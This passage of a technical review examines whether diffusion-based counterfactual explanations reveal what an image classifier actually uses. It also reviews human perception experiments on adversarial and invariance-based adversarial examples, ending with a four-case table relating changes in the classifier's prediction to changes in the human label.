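The random network never changed its own prediction to the target class, but with the projection, the trained classifiers classified 14% to 23% of its images as that class. A random network's gradient contains no information about leopards, and the effect almost disappeared without the projection, so the robust classifier must have supplied the leopard features.

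The same figures show that a trained classifier also contributes. With the projection, Swin recognised the target class in 54% of the images made for ConvNeXt. The share fell to 20% when ConvNeXt's gradient was used alone, without the projection, and to 14% when the robust gradient was paired with the random network instead of ConvNeXt. DVCE's images therefore reflect both classifiers, and a viewer cannot tell which one a particular stripe or ear came from.

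Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the classifier under study doesn't assign to the target class. This would have removed all the random network's images. But it wouldn't help with an accurate classifier, which will label a realistic image of a leopard correctly whether or not the classifier's gradient influenced the image.

### What a flip in unrelated classifiers shows

Väth and colleagues used the other classifiers as an inexpensive substitute for human judges. Following Freiesleben's misclassification criterion, they counted an image as adversarial if only the classifier under study assigned it to the target class. By this standard, many of DVCE's images for standard classifiers were adversarial. They argue that this shouldn't count against the method, because it shows that the classifiers rely on features that have little to do with the class.

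If an edit also flips the predictions of unrelated classifiers, its effect isn't an accident of one network's weights. But the true label may not have changed, since classifiers trained on the same photographs can share a fault. The iStockphoto watermark misled all three classifiers that Boreiko and colleagues tested it on, and adversarial noise also transfers between networks. As the random network demonstrates, these flips also don't show that the classifier under study uses the altered features.

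An edit's failure to flip other classifiers is just as ambiguous. If someone puts sand behind a cow and one classifier switches to "camel", classifiers trained on more varied backgrounds should still output "cow". The edit would fail the transfer test because it reveals something peculiar to the classifier under study.

Bender and colleagues, and later Bender and Morik, avoid this problem by testing edits on a model trained to imitate the classifier. A good imitator would also have learned to associate sand with camels, so an edit to the sand should pass the test. Noise that exploits the original network's exact weights should usually fail. But the test can't detect superfluous changes. If a classifier uses only ears and the generator redraws both the ears and the fur, the edit will change both models' predictions.

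### A text-to-image model in place of the second classifier

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, removed the robust classifier altogether. Their new method, UVCE, uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. With a deterministic way of removing noise, the finished image depends only on the model's inputs, which are the starting noise $z$, the encoded description $c$ and an encoded "empty" description $n$ that the model uses for comparison. UVCE adjusts all three by gradient ascent, with separate values of $c$ and $n$ for every denoising step:

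$$\max_{z,\, c,\, n} \; \log p_t(x') - \lambda \left\| (1 - S) \odot (x' - x) \right\|^2, \qquad x' = g(z, c, n)$$

Here $g$ stands for the whole generation process and $p_t$ for the classifier's probability of the target class. The mask $S$ is close to 1 on the main object and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the penalty applies only to changes in the background. (A second penalty does the same for the compressed version of the image that Stable Diffusion works with.)

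The search needs a good starting point, so UVCE first finds inputs that reproduce the photograph, using an automatically written caption such as "an image of a dog at the beach". It then replaces the original class name in the caption with the target's, changing "dog" to "cat", while another technique preserves the picture's layout. UVCE uses the classifier's gradient only after these steps.

In a user study, participants preferred UVCE to DVCE in 59.5% of cases and DVCE in 18.1%. They found 76.0% of UVCE's images realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, and saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3% of UVCE's images and 63.7% of DVCE's. But a text-to-image model that generated realistic images of the target class without using the classifier would also do well on these questions.

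Wang and colleagues object that the class name in the caption brings in what Stable Diffusion has already learned about the class. Augustin and colleagues report that swapping the name alone often leaves the target's probability low and alters more of the picture than necessary, so the classifier does have some influence. Comparing the finished image with the one just after the swap, rather than with the original photograph, would therefore be a better guide to the classifier, although the difference would also include the effect of the distance penalty.

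Using the mask also assumes that the classifier relies on the object rather than the background. The object can change freely while the background stays fixed, so the counterfactual for a classifier that recognises camels by the sand would probably show a camel on grass. Augustin and colleagues reverse the mask to examine single network units that they suspect respond to backgrounds. Strengthening one such unit added sand around a fiddler crab, and weakening it removed the sand. The probability of "fiddler crab" changed greatly, although the crab stayed nearly the same.

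In another example, strengthening a feature associated with great white sharks in a photograph of a fireboat changed the surface of the water and made the classifier predict "great white shark", though the boat was still visible and there was no shark in the picture. Knowledge of what sharks look like can't explain this change in prediction, so images like this one are stronger evidence about a classifier than a perfect image of a shark would be.

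Farid and colleagues use a diffusion model to filter the classifier's gradient. A diffusion model that accepts class names or descriptions can predict the noise in an image with and without the target class's name, and the difference points towards that class. Their method compares this direction with the classifier's gradient at each small region of the compressed image and discards the gradient where the angle between them exceeds about 50°. On ImageNet, a version of the filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but reduced the share of successful flips from 98.4% to 83.1%. The filter removes adversarial noise, but it should also remove any shortcut that the classifier really uses and the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

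Wang and colleagues use neither class names nor robust guides. They adjust only the starting noise of a model that turns an image into a video, and only the classifier's gradient points towards the target class, so they call the results faithful. This answers the objection about auxiliary classifiers, but the video model still determines which changes are easy to make, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on videos from the classifier's field.

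### When the classifier is part of the generator

Oueslati and colleagues build a classifier into the diffusion model. Their method, C-VCE, places a concept bottleneck in the middle of the denoising network. Each number in this layer stands for a named attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". During training, the network learns to predict these attributes from a noisy image and to use them to help remove the noise.

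To make a counterfactual, a user overwrites one attribute, for instance by setting "smiling" from 0 to 1. The network then predicts the noise twice, once with the user's attributes $c'$ and once with the attributes it infers from the image itself, and combines the results:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c') - w\,\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$$

With $w = 3$, the main setting, this is four times the first prediction minus three times the second, which exaggerates the effect of overwriting the attribute. A mask limits the edit to regions where a classifier's gradient is large, and a separate term keeps the rest of the image close to the original.

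It is unclear which classifier the result explains. An ordinary counterfactual search changes the image until the classifier's output changes. Here the user sets the internal classifier's output by hand, and the generator produces an image to match. An external classifier then measures how often the edit worked. The paper's overview of the method also attributes the mask to an external classifier. If so, that classifier influences where the image changes but not what appears there.

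On CelebA portraits, 97.9% of C-VCE's edits flipped the external classifier's label, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. C-VCE's edits were smaller, with an average L1 change of 0.0156 against 0.0227. The high flip rate shows that the external classifier detects the smiles C-VCE draws, but not that it uses the same parts of the face that C-VCE altered.

Oueslati and colleagues also tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The DVCE variant succeeded in 74.8% of cases by pasting on facial hair with visible flaws. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% because it mostly left the face unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues count this in C-VCE's favour, since it respects the correlations in the data. But the DVCE variant's flawed images are more informative for someone who wants to understand the external classifier. They show that the classifier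 usually detects a beard on a woman's face, while C-VCE's images would suggest the opposite.

When the target was "male", C-VCE kept long hair and removed make-up. Oueslati and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which some men have long hair. C-VCE's edits are therefore evidence about the associations in CelebA. They would be evidence about a particular classifier only if that classifier had learned the same associations, or if someone used the model's own concept layer as the classifier. Even then, someone would have to feed the finished image back in and check that the layer now predicts the new attribute.

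### Why the smallest realistic change can mislead

Bender and colleagues accept the use of a generative model but reject the usual goal of finding the closest realistic image with a different prediction. They argue that correctly showing what the classifier uses matters more than image quality, and that the closest image can mislead. In their example, a portrait already lies almost on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", so a faint combination of unrelated changes is enough to flip the prediction. A viewer would learn more from a decisive change to the mouth alone, even if it is larger.

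They replace the single goal with three, which they take from a 1993 account of explanation by William Swartout and Johanna Moore. An explanation should be faithful to the model, understandable, and sufficient for someone to act on. Their method, SCE, has a mechanism for each:

1. For faithfulness, it searches with its smoother imitation of the classifier, which learns from adversarially altered images, blends of images and softened labels.
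2. For understandability, it restores unneeded parts of the original image after every step. ACE does this only once, at the end.
3. For sufficiency, it looks for several counterfactuals and blocks changes that an earlier one has already used. If the first removes a person's bow tie, the next has to find something else.

SCE's smoother network is also a second model, so the objection to DVCE applies here too, but less strongly. The smoother network is trained on the decisions of the classifier under study and should pick up its shortcuts, whereas DVCE's robust classifier was trained on the true labels and may never have learned that classifier's faults. However, the smoothing probably removes some non-robust features, and if Ilyas and colleagues are right, a standard classifier relies partly on such features.

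### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they know the classifier's rule. Bender and colleagues set up such a case with artificial images of squares, like those Bender and Morik later used. The square's brightness determines the label, but the background's brightness is correlated with the label. The classifier learned to rely on the background, which covers far more pixels, so a faithful counterfactual should change the background.

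The table gives the results for a ResNet-18. The second column is the share of successful flips that also fooled an imitator with different starting weights. The third compares how often the counterfactuals changed the background with how often the background really dominated, so 100% is ideal. The last column shows how much of the classifier's error disappeared after a simulated user who knew the true labels corrected the counterfactuals and the classifier was retrained.

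| Method | Flipped | Of these, also flipped the imitator | Background changes, relative to the ideal | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |

Only SCE reliably found the background. ACE's perfect score in the second column comes from very few images. When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing from SCE, it flipped only 2% of predictions. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and fewer than half of those edits fooled the imitator.

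They also planted shortcuts in real images. In one experiment, they added a copyright tag to the corner of CelebA portraits so that the tag correlated with smiling. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of a ResNet-18's error, compared with 37.8% for ACE. SCE's advantage was smaller for tissue samples whose malignant cases all came from one hospital (22.0%, compared with 16.3% for FastDiME). On portraits without the tag, ACE's smiles fooled the imitator slightly more often than SCE's (98.0%, compared with 92.6%).

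SCE's success on the squares depends on details of the set-up. In the later experiment by Bender and Morik, only 36% of its edits passed the imitator test. That classifier was trained from scratch, whereas the earlier one started from weights pretrained on photographs, which may explain part of the gap. Edits from their own method, DiDAE, passed even less often, but retraining with its images still removed up to 82.6% of the error, close to SCE's 88.8% in the same test. Edits can therefore help an engineer repair a classifier even if most of them fail to flip its prediction. DiDAE had an advantage in this experiment because its image encoder had learned to output the positions and brightnesses that the researchers used to build the pictures.

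A planted shortcut also allows a direct swap test. One could train a second classifier on squares whose background is unrelated to the label, then run the same method on the same images with both classifiers. The edits should change the background for the first classifier and the square for the second. If the edits look alike, the generator is determining them rather than the classifier. The test requires classifiers that disagree about realistic images, so the earlier two-pixel classifiers A and B, whose scores match on every realistic image, would not work.

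Ordinary photographs can serve as a check on faults that nobody planted in the classifier. Farid and colleagues took objects that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled and generated counterfactuals towards the correct class. In one, a young bald eagle gained an adult's white head, which suggested that the classifier needed this feature to label the bird correctly. They then collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. It also mislabelled 74% of painted wooden spoons and 48% of closed-toe sandals, two other faults that the counterfactuals had suggested. No generator made or altered these photographs, so the errors are real. But young eagles differ from adults in more than head colour, so painting the heads white in the same 50 photographs would test the explanation more directly.

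## Whether people see the class the classifier reports

Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example depends on whether the classifier's new label is wrong, so applying it requires knowing what people see in the altered image. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers assumed they knew this. They assumed that the original label was still correct if the change was small, and that the correct label had changed if the edit looked convincing to them. Perception experiments test these assumptions by showing altered images to larger groups of people.

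### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns. The viewer then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers made each perturbation using ten networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 of the 255 brightness steps (the L-infinity limit), which is large enough for people to notice.

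To test whether the perturbations caused mistakes just by making the picture messier, Elsayed and colleagues turned each one upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped versions had the same size and texture, but they changed fewer than 1.5% of the predictions of two networks that had not been used to make the perturbations. The upright versions fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

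In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and estimated that the upright perturbations also raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the flipped version. In another condition, which had a slightly larger perturbation limit of 40 steps, neither of the two answers was right. For example, viewers might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". They chose the target class significantly more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than hide detail.

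Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled their viewers without changing the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. The true label therefore has to come from people who have had time to look. If a 63-millisecond glimpse counted as competent judgement, some of these images would have changed class. But extra time may not fully remove the effect. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They suggest that the perturbations may work partly by obscuring useful parts of the image.

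### Subtle perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with much smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. In each experiment, about 390 participants looked at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

In one experiment, the researchers perturbed the two copies of a photograph towards different classes, neither of which it showed. A participant might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The question alternated between the two target classes, and people's answers to the same pair changed with it, so they weren't just choosing the cleaner copy. With a limit of 2 steps, people picked the copy perturbed towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used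 to make the perturbations picked that copy 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with the size of the perturbation but averaged only 5 to 7 percentage points across all four sizes.

A bias this small doesn't change the true label, so a classifier that labels one of the omelettes "cat" is still wrong. When people had to classify single images, they made relatively few errors even with a limit of 16 steps. But the results suggest that people have some sensitivity to the patterns that classifiers respond to. People more often chose perturbations from networks based on self-attention, which compares distant parts of an image directly, than those from convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely.

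Forced choices can also make people and classifiers seem more alike than they are, because viewers must pick the label that fits best even if they see none of the listed options in the image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could reliably anticipate a machine's label, even for images that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and highly variable. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the experiments, agreement fell to near chance.

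### Perturbations from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by using robust networks to make the perturbations. Their 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal classes. The main results cover L2 budgets of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A budget of 30, spread over the 150,528 numbers in each image, allows a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per number, below the limit of 32 that Elsayed and colleagues used.

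At a perturbation budget of 30, a ResNet-50 with an L2 training budget of 3 produced images that people assigned to a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations from a standard network barely affected people's choices, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target class didn't work within this budget either. Training budgets of 1 and 10 gave less effective perturbations than a budget of 3, which is consistent with earlier evidence that moderately robust networks have the most recognisable gradients.

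Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people's answers changed, so brief exposure is less likely to explain the changed answers here than in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, although nobody had unlimited time. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as disruptions of human perception, which assumes that the original photograph's class is the right answer. If the true label is what people see in the altered picture, many of these images have changed class, and a classifier that reports the new class is correct. The averages aren't enough to determine the label of any particular image, since some images had only two viewers.

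A perturbation also had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted a separately trained robust network of the same type. Suppose a change of 10 flips the network's prediction from "dog" to "bird", and a change of 20 makes people see a bird. An image between 10 and 20 is an adversarial example, because it still looks like a dog. If the search continues past 20, the label "bird" becomes correct. The same search on the same classifier can therefore produce either kind of image, depending on how large a change it allows.

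### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

A robust classifier can still differ from people about where one class ends and another begins. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images that two robust ImageNet classifiers label differently with high confidence. For classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and two different classes $A$ and $B$, they searched the inputs of BigGAN for an image $x$ that maximises

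$$\log f_1(A \mid x) + \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

The first classifier might label the image a lion, for instance, and the second a race car. The researchers made 1,008 such images, using four classifiers and eight classes. For each image, ten of the sixty participants chose between $A$ and $B$, with no time limit.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The design fixes the average at 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always disagree and every human answer matches exactly one of them. None of the four did clearly better than the others. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a classifier whose judgements matched people's could have scored about 86%, while the others scored lower. People were not guessing, since the majority vote of the other viewers predicted an individual's answer at least 85% of the time.

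The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The search selected images on which robust classifiers disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs. But counterfactual searches also produce images that aren't ordinary photographs, so a robust classifier's labels for them can't replace human labels.

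### Edits that change the human label but not the prediction

The reverse error occurs when people see a new class and the classifier keeps its old prediction. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, so that every output corresponds to exactly one image. Its output has two parts, the class scores $z_s$ and the remaining information $z_n$, which the prediction ignores. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining information $\tilde{z}_n$ of another and ran the network $F$ in reverse:

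$$x' = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$$

The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, with approximately equal scores.

These changes can be of any size, which makes the error easy to find. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that one could replace an 8 with any unaltered digit that the classifier happens to mistake for an 8. They therefore add a size limit. If $O(x)$ is the human label, an invariance-based adversarial example $x^*$ must satisfy

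$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \leq \epsilon$$

People must also be able to recognise some class in $x^*$, and the classifier must have labelled the original correctly.

They made such images from MNIST digits without consulting any classifier:

1. Take a test image, for example an 8.
2. Search the training images of other digits, shifting and rotating each one slightly, for the one closest to the 8. This might be a 3.
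3. Change the 8 to look more like that 3. For the L0 version, group the pixels that differ into clusters and copy only some of the clusters. For the L-infinity version, change each pixel by no more than the limit.

The L0 version changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in the successful cases. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

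Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. That happened for 55% of the L0 images, 21% of the L-infinity images with a limit of 0.3, and 37% with a limit of 0.4. Editing by hand raised the success rate at the 0.4 limit to 88%. All the raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

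The table shows how often three classifiers gave the new human label to the automatically altered images that had changed class for people.

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The L-infinity columns are based on few images, and some changes were larger than the robust classifiers were trained to withstand. Still, the standard classifier agreed with people most often in every column. When the researchers trained a series of classifiers with different budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget grew.

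A classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can still disagree with people about what an altered image shows. One classifier came with a proof that it would give at least 87% of MNIST test images their original label after any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it is based on the original label being the right answer even when people no longer see that digit.

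### Why the classifier needs a larger edit

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, describes a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This makes it very robust to L-infinity changes on MNIST, where most pixels are already nearly black or white. But if someone adds grey strokes with a brightness of 0.4 to a 1, a person may see a 4, while the classifier turns the strokes black and its prediction stays the same.

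Adversarial training can have a similar effect if its budget is too large. For an image $x$ with label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives it another human label as

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

where $\bot$ means that people recognise no class. If the training budget exceeds $\epsilon^*(x)$, the training rewards the classifier for keeping the label $y$ on some images that people would label differently.

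A simplified version of their theoretical model shows how a classifier can do this and still be accurate. Suppose the first feature is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and people judge only by its sign. A second feature is 1 or −1 and matches the class in 98% of the collected images. An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second, so robust training favours the second. A person changes the label after a shift of just over 0.5 in the first feature. The classifier's prediction doesn't depend on that feature and changes only after a shift of more than 1 in the second.

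Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test images contain the same coincidence. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even though it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Shifting and rotating the training images made classifiers agree with people more often, but those with large training budgets still did worse than a standard classifier.

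A smaller budget leaves the opposite error, because pixel distances don't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its prediction under every change of that size would still report a goldfinch when the picture shows a pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance without this mismatch is as hard as solving the classification task.

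Current robust classifiers for photographs have much smaller budgets, such as the L2 budget of 3 in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, where people needed a larger change than the classifier did. A very robust classifier for MNIST digits may need a larger edit than a person does, but for photographs the classifier's prediction usually changes first.

### The four cases

The table covers images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. It assumes that viewers have enough time and agree on a label both before and after the change.

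| Prediction | Human label | Kind of image | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Variation that affects neither | A photograph with weak random noise |
| Changed | Unchanged | Ordinary adversarial example | A cat with faint noise labelled "dog"; a cow on sand labelled "camel"; the successful attacks of Elsayed and colleagues |
| Unchanged | Changed | Invariance-based adversarial example | An 8 that people now read as a 3 but the classifier still labels "8" |
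| Changed | Changed | Counterfactual image with a correct label, if the new labels match | A 4 redrawn as a 9; many of the strongest edits of Gaziv and colleagues |

An image can change considerably and still belong in the first row. *L-WISE* (2024) uses a robust network to perturb photographs towards their own class, which makes the class easier for people to recognise. In one case, something resembling a second antelope appeared in the foreground, but the correct label was still "antelope".

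In the last row, the label people give the image and the label the classifier gives it can both change and still disagree. For example, if an edited image of a horse looks like a donkey to people and the classifier labels it "zebra", the classifier is wrong.

The row also depends on the starting image, as Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) point out. Suppose a classifier labels a certain 5 as "3". The image is an ordinary adversarial example if someone made it by altering another 5, and an invariance-based one if they started from a 3. The misclassification criterion covers both, but Freiesleben's full definition includes only the first, because it requires the prediction to change.

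Some images don't fit the table because people disagree about them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to generate digits near the decision boundaries of several classifiers. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people for 19,943 images, and people clearly disagreed about more than half of the images. Part of this disagreement reflects consistent differences between people. When the researchers held back some of each person's answers, a network adjusted to that person's other answers predicted them about 5 percentage points better than a network adjusted to the whole group. Some of the disagreement could also be careless mistakes, since each image received only about six answers.

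The row for such digits can depend on how researchers count votes. If 60% of viewers read an altered 3 as a 5, a majority rule puts the digit in one of the rows where the human label has changed. Under the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used for their success rates, the digit has no agreed new label and belongs in none of the four rows.
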